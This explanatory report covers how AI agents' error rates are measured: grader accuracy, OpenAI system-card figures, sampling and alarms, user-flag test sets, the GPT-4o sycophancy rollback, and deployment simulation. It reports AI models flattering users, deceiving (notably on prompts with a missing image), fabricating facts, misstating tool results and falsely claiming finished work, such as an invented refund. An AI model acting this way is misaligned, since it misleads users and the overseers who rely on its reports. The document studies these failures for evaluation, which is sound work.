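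Measuring specificity precisely takes many human checks. If experts confirm that 500 claims are true and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them, its specificity is 0.98, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. With that margin alone, the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 2.3% to 5.3%.

A more direct method is to have experts check two random samples, one of claims that the grader flagged and one of claims that it passed. In the example, they would find that about 61.6% of the flagged claims and 0.8% of the passed claims were false. Weighting these rates by 5% and 95% gives 3.8% again. Both samples are necessary because, although most of the errors are among the flagged claims, the passed claims are so numerous that they contain 77 of the 385 false ones. A company that checked only the flagged claims would miss those 77.

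The grader may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. For instance, it might miss more errors in confident, well-organized prose. A fair comparison therefore requires people to check answers from both models.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI has not kept publishing this measurement. The table shows which prompts OpenAI used for the factual error figures in later system cards and in the GPT-5.4 launch announcement.

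| Release | Prompts used to measure factual errors | Rate for typical use? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative prompts, as well as public tests | Yes |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | SimpleQA | No |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative prompts | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Prompts on which users had flagged errors | No |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged | No |
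| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged | No |

OpenAI does not appear to have published a factual error rate for typical use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes almost the same method as the August card: representative prompts, a grader with web access, and error rates for both claims and responses, where a response counts if it has a major error. According to the website Aigazine, the newer card puts GPT-5 Thinking's error rate at 1.1% of claims, down from 4.5% in the August card, and 7.3% of responses, up from 4.8%.

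A better model would normally lower both rates, so the method probably changed. If responses still contained about 7.5 claims each, a claim-level rate of 1.1% would mean 0.08 wrong claims per response. A response-level rate of 7.3% would then require almost every wrong claim to be a major error in a separate response. More likely, the new grader split answers into many more claims, or the answers had become longer. The mix of prompts may also have changed. Some requests, such as those for a poem, produce no facts to check, so leaving them out would raise the response-level rate without affecting the claim-level rate.

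The card doesn't explain the difference. It warns that figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from those published at launch, but this difference is too large to call slight. The fair comparison is within the December card, where GPT-5 Thinking has 1.1% and GPT-5.2 Thinking has 0.8%. OpenAI cautiously summarizes this result as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors". The fall from 4.5% to GPT-5.2's 0.8%, again as reported by Aigazine, therefore doesn't show a fivefold improvement.

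OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), was less cautious, advertising 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1. With search, the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, or by about 30%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, or by about 6%, so a company that runs the model without a search tool would have seen little of the advertised gain. OpenAI also ran this comparison at the highest reasoning effort, which many users don't choose, and noted that the models that detected the errors can make mistakes themselves.

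The figures for GPT-5.4 can't extend this series because they come from hard cases, prompts where users had flagged errors. On these prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. These percentages can't be used to adjust GPT-5.2's 0.8% figure. The same applies to the comparisons in the cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

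### Deception rates are not factual error rates

OpenAI still used representative prompts in its system cards from GPT-5.4 on, to estimate how often a model would produce forbidden content or deceive users. In the GPT-5.6 card, these estimates come from deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model. They include rates for concealed uncertainty, fabricated facts and misreported work.

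*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports "fabricated facts" in 267.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.2's responses in ordinary use, or 0.27%. This category is narrower than hallucination because OpenAI treats fabrication as a form of deception, and the grader reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model that sincerely repeats a wrong date from a web page has made a factual error without fabricating anything. Aigazine's figure for responses with a major factual error is 5.8%, more than 20 times the fabrication rate.

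False alarms also distort the counts most for rare categories. If 1 response in 1,000 contains a fabricated fact, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.999 will correctly flag 80 responses in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 100. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that a fairly large share of its flags are wrong.

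The GPT-5.2 card gives a deception rate for live traffic alongside results on hard cases, so readers can see how far the two can differ. The live figures come from A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model before its general release. OpenAI ran automated monitors over large samples of the models' reasoning in those conversations.

| Deceptive responses | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
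|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts chosen to elicit deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

Deception fell by almost four-fifths in live traffic but rose in three of the five tests. The worst result came from prompts that demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as a single whole number, which didn't allow the model to say that the image was missing. Such prompts may be rare in ChatGPT, but a company that connects an agent to its accounting software may use them routinely. For that company, the test could be a better guide to how often its agent will deceive than the average over ChatGPT's users.

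### Choosing what to sample

A rate published at release covers only the period when it was measured. A company that runs an agent needs to repeat the measurement because its customers, documents and tools keep changing.

The sample has to be drawn at random rather than from complaints, because complaints leave out errors that nobody noticed. But a random sample covers only the records it was drawn from. The production samples used by Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Much of the work people give to agents falls into those groups.

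The overall error rate can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of the shop's conversations concern deliveries, with errors in 1% of responses, and 10% concern refunds, with errors in 11%. The overall rate is 2%. If refunds grow to 20% of conversations after the holidays and the error rate for each task stays the same, the overall rate rises to 3%.

Stratified sampling deals with this by drawing a separate random sample for each task. A simple random sample of 3,800 responses would include about 380 on refunds, enough to measure their 11% error rate to within about 3.1 percentage points. If the shop instead draws 1,900 responses from each group, the margin for refunds falls to 1.4 points. The shop then weights the two error rates by each group's actual share of traffic, 90% and 10%, to get an overall rate about as precise as the one from the simple random sample.

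OpenAI ran a similar check in the GPT-5.2 system card, using a model to sort prompts into areas such as law, finance and current events. With browsing enabled, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five areas listed. This is reassuring for those areas but doesn't show how often the model hallucinates in others.

### Setting an alarm

Sampling error limits how quickly a company can notice a change. The usual formula for the number of responses needed in each of two periods is:

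responses per period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 responses in each period. A rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is just as large in relative terms but takes about 39,000.

These numbers are for a perfect grader. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from 3.56% to 4.34%. The difference is smaller and there are more false alarms, so the company needs about 9,800 responses in each period to detect the rise. Improving the grader may be cheaper than grading two and a half times as many conversations.

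These calculations count responses rather than claims because errors tend to cluster within a response. Five hundred responses may contain 3,800 claims, but those claims provide less information than the same number drawn from separate responses.

The formula also helps explain why hard cases are appealing. To detect a 10% relative improvement on a response-level error rate of 5.8%, a developer would have to grade about 24,000 responses from each model. On a set of hard cases with an error rate of 40%, the developer would have to grade only about 2,300 from each.

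A company with a long record can use a simpler rule. If its usual error rate is 2%, it should find about 80 errors in a weekly sample of 4,000. The count will normally fall within about 27 of that, which is three standard deviations. An alarm set at 107 errors would rarely go off while the rate stayed at 2%, but if the rate rose to 3%, it would go off in about nine weeks out of ten.

Tracking more kinds of error produces more false alarms. A company that tracks 20 kinds every week, with a 5% false-alarm risk for each, should expect about one false alarm a week. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI accepted a 10% risk per category and did not correct for testing several categories, so its smaller reported changes deserve some skepticism.

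A change in the grader can also set off an alarm. If its developer updates the underlying model, or the web pages it consults change, the same answers can receive different marks. The company can check for this by keeping a fixed set of answers that experts have already judged and grading it again every month. When it replaces the grader, it should run the old and new versions on the same responses to measure how much of any change in the error rate comes from the switch. The fixed set eventually becomes outdated because a better agent makes subtler mistakes, so experts also have to judge some new responses each time.

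### When a sample contains no errors

If a check of n independent responses finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If a shop checks 300 refund conversations and finds no invented refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 50,000 refund conversations a year would leave 500 customers expecting refunds they never receive. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 checked conversations with no invented refunds. If the grader catches only 80% of such errors, the upper limit on the rate after n checked conversations rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and the shop would need to check 37,500.

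The rule of three applies to errors that the checker knows to look for, and new kinds of error are harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 for unfamiliar forms of misbehavior. If one specific, known error were absent from a sample of that size, the rule would put an upper limit of about 0.0004% on its rate. The team's threshold for new types was about 0.003%, roughly seven times higher, because they assumed that they would reliably notice a new type only after at least ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. A new failure could therefore have occurred in 1 of every 100,000 responses, or about seven times in the sample, which is too few for the team to expect to find it.

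### Changes within one model's deployment

An agent's error rate can change even when its developer hasn't released a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT across successive GPT-5 models. They compared how much each rate varied while a single model was deployed with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models.

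Among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, however, differences between models exceeded those within a deployment. For example, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1. A new model can therefore bring a sudden increase in one kind of error even if most other kinds change less than they would have in an ordinary month.

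The result covers 20 categories, including sexual content, harassment and deception about tool use, but not a general factual error rate. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standard instructions during these periods, so some of the variation may reflect new instructions rather than new requests from users. Chance may also contribute, since a category with five expected cases in a weekly sample can easily have three one week and eight the next.

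Researchers who compare an old model's last week with a new model's first week could credit the new model with a change that would have happened anyway. An A/B test avoids this because both models serve randomly chosen users on the same days.

When an error rate rises without a new model, stored requests can help find the cause. Suppose the shop's error rate was 2% in December and 3% in January. The shop can run December's requests through January's agent, with the order records and policies as they stood in December, and grade the new answers with the same grader. If the rate is still about 2%, the rise probably came from a change in what customers ask or in the shop's records. If it is about 3%, something in the agent has changed, such as its instructions or how it uses its tools.

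## User feedback at OpenAI: the GPT-4o rollback and the test set of reported errors

Checking random samples of responses is an expensive way to find errors, because most responses are fine. Users read the responses anyway, and some report mistakes. OpenAI has used user feedback in two ways. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that had been rewarded for responses users liked, and withdrew it within days. It has also turned conversations in which users reported factual errors into a test for new models.

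Users give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choosing between two answers or reporting an error. Implicit feedback is ordinary behavior that a company interprets as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. For example, GPT-5 launched with a router that decides whether a fast or a slow model should answer, and OpenAI trained it partly on when users switched models.

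Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. A user who switches to a slower model may have spotted an error or may just have a harder question. A customer who closes the chat after reading "I have refunded €80" looks satisfied whether or not the agent issued the refund.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing another version, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it sought users' approval at the expense of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

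The problem came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

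The same update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is uncertain.

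### How approval can outweigh truth

Suppose a customer insists that EU law gives buyers 60 days to return an online purchase, when the period is 14 days. The developer scores each possible reply for correctness and approval, both from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average in which approval has weight w. Agreeing with the customer loses d points for correctness and gains g points for approval. Training favors agreement when:

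w × g > (1 − w) × d, which is the same as w > d ÷ (d + g)

If the developer's grader is certain of the law, d might be 1. With an approval gain of 0.6, agreeing then earns the higher reward only if w is above about 0.63. If the grader can barely tell which answer is right, d might be 0.2, and agreeing earns the higher reward once w is above 0.25. Rewarding approval is therefore most dangerous on questions that are hard to check.

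The formula also shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together. For the hard question, where d is 0.2, doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves it below the threshold of 0.25. Now suppose the weight stays at 0.1, but a memory of the customer's opinions lets the model agree in a more pleasing way, raising g from 0.6 to 0.9. The threshold falls to 0.18, which is still above the weight. With both changes, the weight of 0.2 exceeds the threshold of 0.18, so the formula favors agreement. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did see cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

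*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human preferences push models toward sycophancy. In existing data where people had chosen between two responses, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Preference models, which developers train to imitate human choices and use to score responses automatically, sometimes did the same. Optimizing responses for a preference model's score sometimes made them less truthful. The people in this kind of data compared two answers side by side, which is a more careful judgment than pressing a thumbs-up button in the middle of a chat. The study supports the idea that human preferences can make models more sycophantic, but it can't show how much this contributed to GPT-4o's behavior.

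Timing makes the problem worse. The customer who hears "60 days" may press thumbs-up at once and learn that the answer was wrong only when the shop refuses the return a month later, after the developer has recorded the vote. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. As quoted in a 2025 post with the same title on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

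### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No test in the release process tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The test relied on signs of approval |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |

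The A/B test could not independently check whether the answers had improved. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up votes, so a good result was likely even if the answers had only become more agreeable.

Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because the numbers were favorable, despite the testers' subjective unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

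By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring early use, OpenAI could see a problem. That night, as a stopgap to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standard instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later noted that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does.

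The company then committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not have directly blocked a release. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

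In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with the customer whose return the shop refuses, but not with one who never discovers the mistake and may be satisfied for years.

### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to representative conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In an offline test on messages that might elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better.

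OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Compared with the most recent GPT-4o, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The offline score had fallen by 64%, so in this case the offline test matched the change in use fairly well.

OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so the reductions don't show how common sycophancy remained. It also didn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward was used to measure the reductions. If the same grader was used for both, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that this grader detects.

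Less sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean fewer factual errors. Excessive praise for a poem, for example, is sycophantic but contains no checkable claim. Sycophancy does lead to factual error when an agent accepts a user's false statement, as with the misidentified penguin in AgentHallu.

### A test made from users' reports

OpenAI also uses feedback to test new models for factual errors, without counting users' approval in the score. It collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a new model answer. A grader then checks whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI reports both measures in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

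Suppose a user flagged an answer that gave the EU withdrawal period as 60 days. A new model might respond in any of these ways:

| New answer | Contains any error | Repeats the flagged error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, and everything else is right | No | No |
| 14 days, but the agent invents a fee for withdrawing | Yes | No |
| 60 days | Yes | Yes |

The first measure guards against a model that corrects the flagged claim but makes a new mistake in the next sentence, while the second shows whether a known fault is gone.

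The second measure depends on the user being right. Suppose instead that the old model correctly said 14 days, and the user flagged this because they believed the answer was 60. A new model that also says 14 days would be counted as repeating an error, even though it is correct. If 10% of the flags were wrong in this way, a perfect model would appear to repeat 10% of the errors, and it could lower that figure only by agreeing with mistaken users. A developer that trained on such a measure would be rewarding sycophancy again. OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether anyone confirmed the flagged errors before adding the conversations to the set. An evaluator can look for bad flags by examining answers that repeat a flagged claim but in which the grader found no error.

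### Results from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6 Astra

The table's results on user-flagged conversations come from four OpenAI system cards, including *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and from eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*. Models called "Instant" are tuned for quick replies.

| New model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web access, 9.6% fewer without |
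| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; responses 3% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |

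OpenAI explains that the two results for GPT-5.5 differ so much because the model made more claims per response than GPT-5.4. For illustration, suppose that the share of false claims fell by 23%, from 10% to 7.7%, and that errors are independent. A response with 8 claims from the old model would contain at least one error 57% of the time. A response with 10 claims from the new model would contain at least one 55% of the time, about 3% less often. A user who reads only for the answer to one question therefore benefits from the more accurate claims, but someone who copies whole responses into a report gains almost nothing.

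(OpenAI's wording may not mean what it says. A claim can be 23% more likely to be correct only if it was correct at most 81% of the time before. That is possible on a set of hard cases, but OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false.)

GPT-5.6 Sol showed a slight improvement in July and a reduction of roughly 60% in August, but OpenAI tested different versions and compared them with different models. In August, OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large when the models had little time to reason, so a company that runs its agent at high effort should expect a smaller gain.

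The August update also used two other sets of difficult prompts, one of requests that call for many facts and one of medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rate fell by about 60% on all three sets. Luna's fell by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. For Luna, the user-flagged set alone would have understated the improvement on the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

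GPT-6 Astra's results on user-flagged conversations are easy to confuse with the "hallucination rate" that OpenAI kept changing after the model's launch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, now gives that rate as 4.2% on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably tests how accurately the models describe their own capabilities, because the announcement reports elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely to misdescribe them, which matches the ratio of the two figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about this benchmark, not even the number of test items.

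### Why the rates can't be read as prevalence

The user-flagged set contains only conversations in which a user noticed and reported what looked like a mistake by an earlier model. Like other sets of hard cases, it therefore can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use.

Testing on conversations in which the old model made mistakes can also exaggerate an improvement. For example, two models might each answer 5% of questions wrongly, independently of each other, and repeat 80% of their mistakes when asked again. If an evaluator collects 100 questions that the old model answered wrongly and asks both models those questions, the old model will get about 80 wrong and the new one about 5. The new model will appear to make about 94% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate.

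Real models from one company probably share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect. The effect also depends on which models made the mistakes in the set. If most of the conversations came from models older than both of those compared, neither would have a built-in disadvantage. An evaluator can remove much of the bias by collecting flagged errors from both models and testing both on the combined set, but only after the new model has users.

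### Which errors users report

For an error to reach the developer, the user has to notice it and then take the trouble to report it:

reporting rate = share of errors that users notice × share of noticed errors that they report

A reporting rate of 5% could mean that users notice half of all errors and report a tenth of those, or that they notice a tenth and report half of those. In the first case, a more visible report button would help. In the second, showing users the evidence behind each answer, such as the relevant line of the returns policy, would help more.

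Customers would report the shop's four false statements at very different rates. A customer knows when the headphones arrived, so a wrong delivery date is easy to spot. They would notice the false refund only when the money failed to arrive. They may learn at the post office that the shop doesn't cover return postage, and may never learn that the legal period is 14 days. Reports therefore overrepresent errors about things users already know, even though people often consult an agent about things they don't know.

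Even a long-established reporting system can miss most of the problems it is meant to collect. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of systems for reporting drugs' side effects. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. That figure can't be transferred to AI agents, because a side effect is different from a chatbot's wrong answer and the people reporting side effects are often doctors.

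User reports are noisy as well as incomplete. Even the people who checked claims for OpenAI's GPT-5 evaluation disagreed with its grader a quarter of the time, and ordinary users have less time to check and a personal stake in the answer. A customer may flag "you must pay for return postage" because they dislike it and not flag "we cover return postage" because they like it, regardless of which is true. If an update made the shop's agent more agreeable, customers could flag fewer answers even as the agent made more errors.

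### Estimating how many errors go unreported

A company can estimate its reporting rate by auditing randomly chosen conversations and counting how many of the errors found there had been flagged by users. Suppose the shop's agent handles 500,000 conversations in a year, and experts check a random 3,000 of them and find errors in 60. Customers had flagged 3 of those 60, so the reporting rate is about 5%.

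Over the same year, customers flagged 800 conversations, and the shop confirmed an error in 500 of them. If 500 is 5% of the total, there were about 10,000 conversations with errors:

total errors = confirmed flags × audited errors ÷ errors found both ways = 500 × 60 ÷ 3 = 10,000

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count fish by tagging some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has tags. The shop has to leave out the 300 flags it couldn't confirm, because using all 800 would raise the estimate to 16,000.

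The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three flagged errors in the audit. The 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 1% to 14%, so the total could be from about 3,600 to 48,000.

The audit alone gives a better estimate. It found 60 errors in 3,000 conversations, a rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.5 percentage points, which corresponds to between 7,500 and 12,500 errors in 500,000 conversations. Adding the flags gives the same central estimate with a much wider range. To measure a reporting rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point, the shop would need about 1,800 audited errors. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to check about 90,000 conversations to find that many.

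The reporting rate also shows roughly how strongly a lack of complaints indicates a lack of errors. At a rate of 5%, a fault that affects 20 customers will produce one report on average and has a 36% chance of producing none. Separate rates for different kinds of error can also change a company's priorities. If customers report 20% of wrong delivery dates but 1% of false statements about the law, then 100 confirmed flags of each kind suggest 500 wrong dates and 10,000 false legal statements. A team that ranked problems by the number of flags would treat the two as equally common.

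Errors that both the customers and the auditors miss make the estimated total too low. If the 3,000 conversations contained 80 errors, and customers had flagged none of the 20 that the auditors missed, the reporting rate would be 3.75% and the total about 13,300. The reporting rate can also change when the agent hasn't. A new button, a news story about AI mistakes or an influx of expert users could all produce more flags, so a company has to repeat the audit before it treats a change in the number of flags as a change in the number of errors.

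### From a report to a repair

A single report can still be valuable because it points to a real failure that a test designer might not have thought of. Turning the report into an improvement takes several steps. For example, a customer might report that the shop's agent promised a refund that never came.

The shop should save the full trajectory, along with the versions of the agent, its instructions and the returns policy that were in use. If the shop keeps only the messages and the customer complains three weeks later, nobody can find out what went wrong.

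A checker then has to verify the report. They compare the disputed claim with the evidence, record how much harm the claim could do, and look for the step where the error began. Here the checker might find in the log that the refund tool returned "ok" without a confirmation number, and that the agent took this as success. The checker should reject any report where the agent was right, even if the customer was annoyed.

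A confirmed error can become a test case. The shop keeps the conversation up to the point of the mistake, including the tool's faulty response, and writes down what a correct answer must contain. It also removes the customer's personal details, which can cause grading errors. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ordinary conversations, it suspected that removing identifying details had caused its grader to wrongly flag some facts as fabricated. If the shop deletes an order number from the record but the agent's answer still includes it, a grader may conclude that the agent made it up.

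A single test case can lead to a narrow fix, so the shop should vary the product, the amount and the wording. It should also include cases where the refund succeeds, since an agent that never confirms a refund would otherwise pass. For errors that customers dispute, it needs cases where the customer is mistaken as well as cases where the customer is right, because an agent trained only on confirmed complaints could learn to always concede.

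The repair depends on the cause. The shop might make the refund tool return a clear failure message, tell the agent to look for a confirmation number, or train the model on similar cases. It should develop repairs using only some of its 500 confirmed errors, say 400, and hold back the other 100 for testing. If the error rate falls to 10% on the 400 but stays at 60% on the 100, the agent has learned to handle those particular cases but not similar ones.

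To re-measure, the shop should first run each test case several times. An agent that still makes an error in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of passing five runs in a row, but only about a 3% chance of passing ten. The shop should also rerun its older test cases, because fixing the refund errors may have caused others. It should retire any test case whose correct answer has changed.

Passing these tests shows that the agent has stopped making the mistakes customers reported. The shop has to check a random sample of its conversations again to find out whether the agent misleads fewer customers overall. If the repair removed a quarter of all errors, lowering the rate from 2% to 1.5%, the shop would need to check about 10,800 responses from before the repair and as many from after it to detect the change reliably. Counting flags would take less work, but a drop from 500 to 375 could equally mean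 that customers had stopped reporting errors.

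## Predicting error rates before release from past conversations

Random samples of live traffic and reports from users can measure an agent's errors only after people have started to rely on it. Developers can run tests on hard cases earlier, but these don't show how often errors will occur in ordinary use. Deployment simulation tries to estimate that frequency before release. The developer takes the openings of real conversations with its current model, has the unreleased model write the next response to each, and counts the errors. Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

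### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each chosen message and everything before it, and discards everything after it.
2. The new model reads each opening and writes the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that the developer doesn't yet track.
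4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts. The share of simulated responses with a given error is the forecast for that error after release.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real responses and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that their headphones arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number, the customer gives it, and the agent issues a refund. A simulation might cut this conversation just after the customer gives the order number and let a new agent continue. If the new agent says it has issued the refund but never called the refund tool, that response counts toward the predicted rate of false reports.

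The simulation covers one response per conversation. Any earlier responses still come from the old agent, and the simulation doesn't show how the customer would have reacted to the new one. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The fifth step lets outsiders hold a developer to its predicted error rate, but it tests only whether the developer predicted the grader's verdicts. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

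### The errors and conversations in the study

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech or support for a user's delusions, and nine concern the model's own conduct. Four of those nine bear most directly on factual reliability:

| Category | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | The model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't |
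| Concealed uncertainty | The model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete |
| Lying about tools | The model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result |
| Misrepresented work | The model claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't |

The shop agent's invented refund would count as misrepresented work, but none of the four categories covers honest mistakes. In its research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI notes that the method could estimate any property of a model's responses. A developer could therefore forecast ordinary factual errors with a grader that searches the web to check claims, though the study didn't try this.

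Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Software first removed account links and identifying details. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, then labeled only the last response in each conversation.

The team left out data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and conversations with file attachments. Only a separate experiment with simulated tools used Codex tasks, which came from OpenAI's employees. A shop that built its agent on GPT-5.4 would have used the API, so the forecasts don't cover its agent.

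### When the team made its predictions

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulations long after release.

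After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the team found two mistakes in its figures. One had weakened a rival method that estimated rates from tests on hard prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, which made that rate look like a worse guide to GPT-5.4 than it was. The simulation had originally scored better on average than the previous model's rates, although the difference could have been chance. Correcting the mistakes made its average score slightly worse than theirs. The team published all three sets of results.

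### Will an error become more or less common?

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases. Tests on hard prompts, which OpenAI already used in its release decisions, predicted it correctly in 54%.

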